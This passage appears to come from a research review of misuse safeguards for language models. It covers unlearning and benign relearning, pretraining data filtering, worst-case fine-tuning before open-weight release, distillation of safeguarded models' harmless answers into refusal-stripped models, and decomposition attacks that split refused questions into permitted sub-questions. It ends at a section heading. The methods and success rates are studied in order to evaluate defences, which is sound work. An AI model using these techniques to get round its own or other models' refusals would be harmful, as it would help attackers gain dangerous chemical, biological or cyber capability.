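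But unlearned knowledge often comes back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied *benign relearning*, in which fine-tuning on harmless text restores what a model appeared to have forgotten. They applied unlearning to two open-weight models to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on general background information from public articles, after checking that it did not directly answer any of the test questions.

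GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the average score was 1.27. Relearning raised it to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. Other unlearning methods had a similar weakness. When the researchers used LoRA for unlearning, one model's score fell from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, depending on the method, and relearning brought it back to between 5.08 and 5.2.

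Those scores are a language model's ratings of answer quality, so they don't prove that the recovered information was correct. Hu and colleagues' experiments with invented or harmless material are stronger evidence that the original knowledge returned. In one, a model had learned the titles of books by fictitious authors and then unlearned them. Fine-tuning on other information about the authors brought back titles that were not in the new data. The model could hardly have guessed them, so they must still have been in its weights.

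A simpler experiment suggests that this happens because unlearning makes each memorised word less likely without breaking the association between them. The researchers trained a model to memorise lists of common first names that repeatedly placed "Anthony" and "Mark" side by side, then used unlearning to stop it producing the pair. After they fine-tuned it on text that included "Anthony" but never "Mark", the model could produce the pair again, depending on how often the original lists had repeated it. After 17 updates, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests with seven repetitions, 23% with three and 0% with one.

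### Does the harmless text have to be on the same subject?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on what that explanation seems to imply, that relearning depends on text about a related topic. An earlier benchmark supported this view, but its datasets differed in size, so models trained on the more relevant ones often received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed every dataset the same number of updates and compared the best results, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

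They proposed that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. To measure it, they counted the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn one piece of text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text).

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The main experiment again used fictitious authors, and the model had to forget the full names of 10 of them. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, while the other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten material, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

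Training on the same-format questions was consistently better at recovering the forgotten names. After 50 updates of gradient ascent, for example, further training on the same people's biographies recovered nothing, but a few updates on other people's names restored the missing ones. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and had affected the names less. Once harmless training restored the wording, the model produced the names again.

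This is a problem for a fine-tuning service that screens data by topic, because the customer's examples may be unrelated to the forgotten subject. Rejecting everything with a similar format would block a lot of legitimate work. But the evidence is strongest for questions and answers that follow a rigid pattern. Counting character edits is a crude way to measure sentence structure, and the similarity scores in the hazardous-knowledge benchmark differed only slightly between datasets. Topic may matter more when the dangerous material has no standard format.

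The finding also suggests a better way to unlearn. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set, so that the model could not satisfy the training objective just by suppressing one wording. After 50 updates of unlearning on these varied questions, the names no longer came back under the same relearning test. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain. Its average score on the retain set was 0.31 out of 1, which is still low, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning.

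Unlearning can also make a model worse at answering innocent questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single word from the forget set could disrupt a model's answer to an unrelated question. They compare this to a backdoor, because unlearning has accidentally trained the model to malfunction when the word appears. For example, a student who mentions a disease in a history question might get a useless answer.

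As a remedy, Dang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the model's internal states while it trains on the retain set, so that it learns to give good answers despite them. They report that this makes the model more reliable without weakening the forgetting. The method addresses the harm to ordinary users, but they did not test whether the model could resist relearning.

### Keeping dangerous material out of pre-training

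Training or prompting a model with harmless text can't recover information it never learned, which is the argument for filtering dangerous documents out of the pre-training data. To test how much difference filtering makes, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on versions without documents on dual-use biology.

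The filter had two stages. A list of key terms picked out documents that might be relevant, and a small classifier could read those documents and clear the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Many of those must have been harmless, but the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests.

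O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with questions on misuse-related biology that were safe to publish. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version that didn't show the model the choices together. The filtered models scored around chance on the harder version.

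The models then went through two kinds of fine-tuning. One, harmless training on encyclopaedia articles, did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred updates.

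That is a large improvement, but 10,000 updates don't cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run would take about 10 hours on a single modern AI chip. At $5 an hour, that costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

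Getting the data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. It is still uncertain how much of it an attacker would need. An attacker could also get some of the missing knowledge from a stronger model's harmless answers, without any dangerous documents.

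Maiwald and colleagues measured how difficult recovery is in protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of some of the training sets. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins while largely preserving their performance on others, and the difference grew with model size.

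The lost performance returned after fine-tuning on the sequences that the filter had removed. For the largest model, this fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79. It took three to six times as much compute as for a model with 650 million parameters, so filtering became harder to undo as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective, but not durable against an attacker with relevant data and modest resources.

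Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a person gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the model a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at it, as intended, but no combination of defences still worked when the model was fine-tuned before the test.

How much that matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. But a model might still help a novice understand or apply it, which their multiple-choice test could not measure.

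Filtering pre-training data seems to be less useful for preventing harmful behaviour than for keeping out harmful facts. Studies that removed toxic text from the data found that the models were sometimes less resistant to attacks, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need only general language skills to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas specific scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. So a developer who filters the data still needs to train the model to refuse.

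### Testing open-weight models before release

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so its ordinary safety scores can understate how dangerous it could be after someone changes it. Some developers therefore try to build the most dangerous version themselves before deciding whether to release the original.

OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing them in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It trained the biology version through reinforcement learning with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

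Neither version matched o3, OpenAI's closed model, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss did not substantially increase the biological capabilities available to the public, though it might increase them slightly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High level, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's training tools. The results contributed to the decision to publish the models.

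This test provides much better evidence than a refusal rate because it measures how capable the model would be after someone removed its refusals. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power, so the test may overstate what most of them could achieve in 2025. But the weights remain available as training methods, data and tools improve, so a model that falls below a risk threshold at release could cross it later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

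The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that developers treat tests of this kind as necessary before any open-weight release. It also recommends that they consider other changes people could make, including merging the model with another one or training it on another model's outputs. According to the framework, current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these changes, so a developer can't assume that the protections in a published model will last.

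OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what existing open-weight models could already do. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but once a slightly more capable model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A series of releases could each pass this test and together greatly increase the capabilities anyone can download.

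## Can one model's harmless answers make another model more dangerous?

An open-weight model can become more dangerous after its release because people keep finding better material to train it on, including answers from other companies' models. Once someone has removed its refusals, it will attempt any task, but it may do hazardous ones badly. A leading closed model could do them better but refuses. Kaunismaa and colleagues studied whether the open-weight model could still learn from the closed one. They fine-tuned open-weight models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions in a field near a hazardous one, then tested them on harmful tasks.

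Kaunismaa and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of them work at Anthropic, which made the main teacher model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students were non-refusing versions of four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Measuring the gain

The main measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

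Here "weak" is the open-weight model's score before training, "tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the score of a leading model that the researchers had jailbroken. If the three scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 4.0, training closed 1.2 points of a 3-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. A negative PGR means training lowered the model's score, and a PGR above 100% means the tuned model outscored the strong one.

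The researchers calculated this for each of eight chemical-weapons tasks and averaged the results with equal weight. They left out any task on which the strong model did not clearly beat the weak one, because dividing by a tiny gap gives erratic percentages.

### What the students learned from

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both the teacher and the strong model, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, the most of the four students. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered 24.7%. These scores come from anchored comparison. The 70B model scored higher, 61.5%, on the less reliable keyword rubric.

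To find out whether the gain really depended on a strong teacher, the researchers tried other material on the same student:

| What Llama 3.3 70B was given | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers | 38.8% |
| The same kind of answers as examples in the prompt, without training (best result) | 17.5% |
| Training on chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| Training on textbook sections paired with questions | −1.7% |

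Training the open-weight models on questions and answers they had written themselves produced small gains at best. So neither the training procedure nor the question-and-answer format explains the improvement.

The textbooks ranged from secondary-school to undergraduate level, so the test provides little evidence about more advanced public material. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the textbook results as evidence that publicly available data are not enough for this kind of gain.

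As far as the researchers could tell, the gain also didn't depend on dangerous content hidden among the harmless answers. They had a model rate the subject matter for possible use in weapons and discarded anything with a high rating, a precaution an attacker would have no reason to take.

### Better teachers

The same Llama model improved more with each successive Anthropic or OpenAI release used as its teacher. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, it recovered 71.1% of the gap. On one task it recovered about 180%, well past the older Claude model.

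The 71.1% is still relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the "strong" score, so it doesn't show how close the student came to its new teacher. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 4.0, recovering 71.1% would take the student to about 3.1. If the new teacher scored 5.0, the student would have closed only about 53% of the gap to it.

Keeping the same measure does, however, show how much the student's own ability rose. Another company's ordinary product launch was enough to produce that rise, without a better method or a better open-weight model.

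More answers also improved performance, with gains continuing up to 10,000 examples on some tasks but levelling off at 500 on others. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues put the number needed for a significant gain at about 1,000.

### Style or substance?

A student model might score better just by copying a stronger model's writing style. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about several subjects, some much closer to the harmful tasks than others.

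| Subject of the harmless answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Same branch of chemistry, same kind of work | 33.7% |
| Same branch of chemistry, different kind of work | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Another branch of chemistry, generally | 11.2% |
| Another branch of chemistry, same kind of work | 7.4% |

(The top figure is lower than 38.8% because the researchers produced this set of answers in a different way.)

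The answers were similar in length and format across subjects, so if style explained the whole gain, every subject should have helped about equally. Style may still explain part of it, since even distant subjects helped a little. General skills may also contribute, because some tasks required skills, such as laboratory safety, that people learn in many sciences. The biology figure probably overstates transfer between subjects, because one of the eight "chemical" tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological weapon.

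Kaunismaa and colleagues find these results somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider could prevent most of the gain without restricting all of science. But it would still have to restrict a large and ordinary part of chemistry, which would be a heavy burden on students and working chemists.

A teacher model can also pass on behaviour unrelated to the subject of its answers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that weakened safety can spread from teacher to student through training data that look benign, and advises particular caution when the two models share a base. This probably doesn't explain the chemistry results, because Claude and Llama come from different developers and the students didn't refuse any requests to begin with.

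Preventing a student model from picking up its teacher's traits would not necessarily prevent it from becoming more capable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports two changes to training that greatly reduced the transfer of a teacher's preference for an animal, which was a stand-in for misaligned behaviour. The student still gained as much capability as from ordinary distillation.

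### How much do the teacher's safeguards help?

The researchers also trained the student on openly harmful answers from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after removing any that mentioned the chemicals in the test tasks. The student recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% when trained on harmless answers produced in a similar way. Limiting an attacker to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. Blocking also tended to go with smaller gains in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), where one newer model consulted another at the time of use.

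The true reduction may be a little smaller than a third. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks, the jailbreak slightly improved Claude's answers, from 2.75 to 2.85 on the 8-point scale. If it did the same for harmful questions, the harmful training set was better than one an unprotected model would normally have produced.

In another respect, the comparison understates the value of safeguards. If the strong model had none, an attacker could ask it directly for the harmful answer, which by definition would close 100% of the gap, with no training needed. Refusals that work force the attacker to settle for a weaker student.

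That advantage shrinks as teachers improve. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus produced a larger gain (71.1%) than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). The researchers made the two training sets differently, but with the older teacher that difference accounted for only about five points, too little to reverse the result.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

Answer length alone could have produced much of this effect. Longer answers tend to get higher scores, and Claude's answers were longer than Llama's. The researchers estimated that on the task most sensitive to length, a student whose answers only grew longer, from about 4,000 characters to Claude's usual 8,000, could appear to recover 44% of the gap, which is more than the main result.

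They therefore steered every model towards answers of 6,200 characters and discarded answers that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. This should remove most of the problem from the main figures. The researchers ran the experiment on the number of training examples before adding this control and could not afford to repeat it, so some of the improvement with more data may just reflect longer answers.

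The researchers used the 20 harmless tasks to check whether the training had only repaired damage caused by removing the students' refusals. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 as released, 0.81 without its refusals, and 1.41 after training on Claude's answers, so repair could account for at most a tenth of the rise from 0.81 to 1.41.

Claude scored 2.75 on the same tasks, so the student closed about 31% of the gap. The expert-checked procedures behind such tasks scored 4.6. The tasks came from research-level chemistry and were probably harder for the models than the weapons tasks. Still, a student can close a good share of the gap to a stronger model and remain well short of a reliable answer.

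Eight tasks are also a small sample, and the published margins of error don't reflect this. The standard error of the average is

SE = (1/K) × √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂ + … + σ_K²/n_K),

where K is the number of tasks, σᵢ² is how much the results vary between answers to task i, and nᵢ is the number of answers. Collecting more answers would push this towards zero even if there were only two tasks. A margin of 3.6 points around 33.7% therefore describes the uncertainty about these eight tasks, and a different eight could give a very different average.

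The gains varied between tasks and were mostly smallest on those that involved producing a chemical agent rather than handling or processing one. Producing the agent is likely to be a major obstacle for a novice, so the average gain may overstate the practical help. The scores also come from an imperfect automated grader, and nobody tried the procedures in a laboratory.

### Did the training teach anything new?

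The word "eliciting" in the study's title suggests that the student models already had the relevant knowledge and the training brought it out. If so, a developer could protect an open-weight model by keeping dangerous material out of its pre-training data. If the harmless answers instead teach the student something new, filtering that data offers less protection.

Kaunismaa and colleagues took four of the tasks and checked how often the student's answers contained a correct overall method before and after training, examining 40 answers per task. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. They conclude that harmless training can teach a model a harmful fact it did not know, and can also make it forget one.

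The evidence of forgetting is fairly strong, but the evidence of learning is weaker. A rate of 0% doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because a model that gave the correct method 3% of the time would still have about a 30% chance of never giving it in 40 answers. The list of correct methods also came from leading models' answers, which may contain errors.

Giving the student examples in the prompt, instead of training it, recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and going from 20 examples to 50 did not help. This is some further evidence that training taught the student something new, because a few good examples might have worked nearly as well as training if it had only needed a reminder of what it knew. However, the comparison is limited because the prompt could hold only 50 examples, while the main training set had 5,000.

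When the researchers supplied the correct method, the trained student generally used it at least as well as the untrained one. The training therefore seems to have improved the student's general skill in the field while also adding or removing particular facts. Filtering could withhold some of those facts, but it can't prevent a model from learning skills from ordinary chemistry.

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest either unlearning or deliberately teaching open-weight models false facts as possible defences, but they tested neither. There is reason to be cautious about unlearning, because unlearned knowledge returns easily after harmless training.

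### Newer models

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the study or published a detailed rebuttal. Its main result comes from Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that are now well behind the best open-weight and closed models. Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to fields such as biology, which may depend more on specific knowledge.

Work on general capabilities suggests that newer models still make useful teachers. Some providers now hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, which gives a student model less to learn from. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), students trained on summaries from leading commercial models gained some capability, though the tests did not cover hazardous subjects.

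Companies may already be distilling leading models on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The smallest alleged campaign, DeepSeek's, had over 150,000 exchanges, at least 30 times the number of training examples in the main chemistry experiment.

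The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations about newer models. They allege in a joint advisory on distillation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Reflection used as the baseline in its biological-weapons trial. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies are neutral, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and the agencies present the matter partly as a threat to American technological leadership.

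Even if the accusations are right, they don't show that these companies' models became more dangerous in chemistry or biology. The companies allegedly targeted mostly abilities such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Answers about coding probably add little to a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, since distant subjects helped little in the chemistry study.

Coding is much closer to hacking, however, so the same answers could plausibly make a student model better at cyberattacks. Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. According to a commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company considers offensive cyber capabilities when thinking about defences against distillation, although its main safety policy has no formal threshold for them.

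Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible because the training data for a model distilled from coding answers contains few refusals. But the distilled model may still have safeguards, since its developer can train it to refuse.

### Assessing a model by itself

A provider usually asks what people could do with its own model. A closed model that never gave a harmful answer would be safe by that standard, even if its harmless answers could make an open-weight model dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focused on attacks against each company's own models and did not address this risk.

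A rough calculation shows what such a framework would have to take into account. Suppose experts consider an open-weight model dangerous once it reaches a certain score. Rearranging the PGR formula gives the score at which a teacher could bring it there:

strong = weak + (threshold − weak) / PGR.

If the open-weight model scores 1.0, the threshold is 3.0 and the PGR is 40%, a closed model that scores 6.0 (1.0 + 2.0/0.4) could bring the open-weight model up to the threshold without ever producing a forbidden answer. This calculation assumes that the PGR stays the same for stronger teachers, which nobody has established, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a prediction.

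In some pairs of models, the teacher may have little to add. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Even closing this gap completely, a PGR of 100%, would hardly change the score. The risk to assess is then what the open-weight model can already do once its refusals are removed.

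Developers have begun to assess their models in the context of others, usually by estimating *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what existing models already make possible. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment covers both absolute and marginal risk (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). OpenAI similarly compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the comparison, acknowledge that they did not give the rivals the same worst-case fine-tuning, so they underestimated what those models could do. If anything, this made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did.

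But this kind of comparison treats the existing models as fixed. A new closed model that refuses all harmful requests is no better than its competitors at answering them, but it can still raise the capabilities of every open-weight model that people train on its answers. A provider would need to measure that effect separately, by fine-tuning some of the best open-weight models on its model's permitted answers.

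Guidance for open-weight developers now commonly recommends testing modified versions of a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends such tests and treats an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower released capability than a closed one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning.

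In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and conceded that the testing would need to be global to be effective. These tests should include training on other models' harmless answers, and developers would have to repeat them, because testing before release can use only the teacher models available at the time. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap with the first teacher and 71.1% with the second, so an assessment based on the first would have been out of date as soon as the second became available.

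## Can a harmful answer be put together from harmless ones?

A safeguarded model's harmless answers can also help someone who never trains another model on them. In decomposition, that person asks about the parts of a harmful task separately and combines the answers. In tests, this has usually worked much better than asking for the harmful answer outright, and with GPT-5 it also worked far better than jailbreaks. It is less clear how much decomposition would help a real person, because nearly all the tests used a second language model instead of a person.

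### Why splitting a task works

Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. Suppose someone wants to slip a program with a deliberate security flaw into a shared software project. Writing a program that the project would accept is hard, but programmers ask for that kind of help every day, so a leading model will give it. Adding the flaw is harmful but much easier, so a weaker model that doesn't refuse may be able to do it.

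*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reported the first measurement with combined models. It used 100 programming questions, with three possible flaws for each. One of Anthropic's Claude 3 models wrote ordinary code, and an open-weight model then edited it to include the flaw. GPT-4 counted an attempt as a success if the program performed its task and contained the flaw. The table shows the results with Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0% alone.

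| Open-weight model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 42.7% of the time, the largest gain of any pairing, although neither model exceeded 3.3% alone. In the "two steps" column, the open-weight model wrote the ordinary code itself and then added the flaw. This hardly helped Llama 2 70B, and Mistral and Mixtral did worse, so the gain came from Opus's code rather than from splitting the task.

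The weaker model still has to be good enough to do its part. Llama 2 13B was given the same code from Opus but succeeded only 4.0% of the time. Mistral and Mixtral could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, so they had less room to improve.

These figures depend on GPT-4's judgement, because Jones and colleagues didn't have security experts check the programs. Opus had also written the programming questions. But grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 3.3% and 42.7%.

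Throughout the experiment, Opus nearly always refused to write flawed code, and the code it did supply was harmless. Training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would therefore have made no difference.

### Questions that weak models fail and safe models refuse

Jones and colleagues did not compare decomposition with jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues also point out that later safeguarded models did not refuse the example tasks from another experiment by Jones and colleagues, on hacking scripts, so there was no reason to split those tasks.

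The 50 biology questions that Brown and colleagues made for measuring uplift avoid this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the 4,800 candidates by making questions from an existing misuse benchmark more harmful. Three filters then reduced their number:

- Three strong models had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Two weaker open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. After this step, 50 biology questions remained.

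The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Chance alone would have removed far fewer, so the weaker models, which anyone could download, must have been able to work out most of the answers Claude had withheld, at least when choosing from four options.

In the attack, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions, sent them to a safeguarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The researchers also tried four jailbreaks, and allowed every method 12 calls to the safeguarded model per question. The table shows the share of the 50 questions answered correctly. Its two decomposition figures are for an existing version of the method and an improved one.

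| Safeguarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3%, 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6%, 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8%, 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0%, 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4%, 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3%, 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0%, 81.2% |

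Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, the hardest of these models to jailbreak. OpenAI's protections held the best jailbreak to 18.7%, but GPT-5 still answered 48.3% of the sub-questions. On several other models, jailbreaks did as well as decomposition or better. One jailbreak was slightly ahead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Brown and colleagues say that decomposition did best there too.

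Decomposition seems to matter most when a provider has made jailbreaks difficult, because it doesn't require the model to break its rules.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5?

The rise from 1.3% to about 50% overstates GPT-5's contribution. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the 1.3% reflects how often GPT-5 refused. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. A fairer baseline is Qwen2.5-7B's score without GPT-5, which was between 27.6% and 33.2% when it wrote the sub-questions and answered them itself. GPT-5's answers therefore added about 20 percentage points.

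Fifty questions is also a small sample. The published margin of error for the 50.6% figure is 2.2 points, but with 50 questions and a score near half, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is too large for this to explain, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

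Splitting the refused questions into sub-questions helped because it drew out information that the strong model would not give in reply to the full question. Brown and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the sub-questions helped by letting models work in stages, which often improves their results on hard problems. They used questions from the original benchmark, which safeguarded models answer without objection. If decomposition were a generally better way to solve problems, it should have raised scores there too, but it did worse than asking directly.

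The same result shows that a weak model working from several partial answers does worse than a strong model answering the whole question. Refusals that force an attacker to split a question therefore leave the attacker with a worse answer, even though they don't prevent the attack.

The gain also depends heavily on the attacker's own model. In a further test, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with larger open-weight models:

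| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5's answers | With Gemini 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3-235B's score, while Gemini added 12 points. A Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's own score. Llama gained the most, but it had refused some questions when working alone, so part of its gain came from greater willingness to answer rather than greater capability.

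Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone, well above the 50.6% that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached with GPT-5's help. An attacker who could run the larger model would have done better to ask it directly than to use the smaller one to question GPT-5. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so these 50 questions probably no longer show much uplift. The principle would still apply to harder questions that the best open-weight models can't answer.

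Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. Decomposition also helped with these, but less, partly because the safeguarded models refused fewer of them.

### Do better models give more useful pieces?

Stronger refusals may not help much if better models also give better answers to the permitted questions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested this with 600 harmful aims. A model that does not refuse requests turned each aim into five questions and reworded them in neutral terms. Eight other models answered them. The first model then combined each set of answers, using only the information they contained.

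Most of the models refused few questions. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of them and partly refused 19.2%, declining but still giving some useful information. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused 11.1%, more than any other model, and its answers generally combined into less useful results than those of the larger Qwen and Gemma models. So refusing more of the questions seems to limit what someone can build from the answers.

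GPT-5 answered only about half of the sub-questions in Brown and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is less careful, because the questions were different and Liao and colleagues had reworded theirs. Some of the reworded questions were still not entirely harmless. One published example is openly about how to keep a false emergency alert believable. GPT-5.2 declined to help with that, then listed features of a good public warning, such as regular updates and a clear source. Those features are useful to an emergency service and possibly to a hoaxer.

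Four language models compared the combined answers in pairs and judged which would help more in achieving the harmful aim. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers tended to win. But the judges often disagreed. When they compared GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, all four agreed on only 20.5% of the aims.

A second test, which scored each result separately from 0 to 1, gives more reason for doubt. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.85. Such a small model is unlikely to have given answers nearly as useful as GPT-5.2's. The scoring rewards text for being specific and convincing, and nobody checked whether the information was correct. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with asking the models directly, so it doesn't measure how much decomposition added.

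Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for expecting the risk to follow a model's quality. Let R be the chance that a model's answers to k permitted questions combine into a forbidden result. Let R* be the same chance for an ideal model that had learned the pattern of answers in its training data perfectly. Then

|R − R*| ≤ √(½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)),

where Δᵢ measures how far the real model's answers to question i differ from the ideal model's. If there are five questions and each Δ is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most √0.025, or about 16 percentage points. As the model improves, each Δ shrinks and R must move closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous, R* may be high, and a better model will come closer to supplying them all.

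We can learn little about real models from the formula, though, because its limit can exceed 1, the most that two probabilities can differ. Each Δ is the total error over all the tokens in an answer, so an error of 0.01 per token in a 300-token answer gives a Δ of 3. Five such answers give a limit of about 2.7. The argument gives a reason why improvement could raise the risk, but it isn't evidence that improvement has done so in any existing model.

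In a small-scale test of the idea, the researchers trained simple models on separate facts taken from 100 everyday how-to instructions, but left out the instructions. Larger models gave the missing instructions a higher probability than smaller models did. The comparison group was another 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training data, so the comparison can't show that the facts caused the increase. Larger models may just have been better at predicting that kind of text.

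### Splitting actions instead of questions

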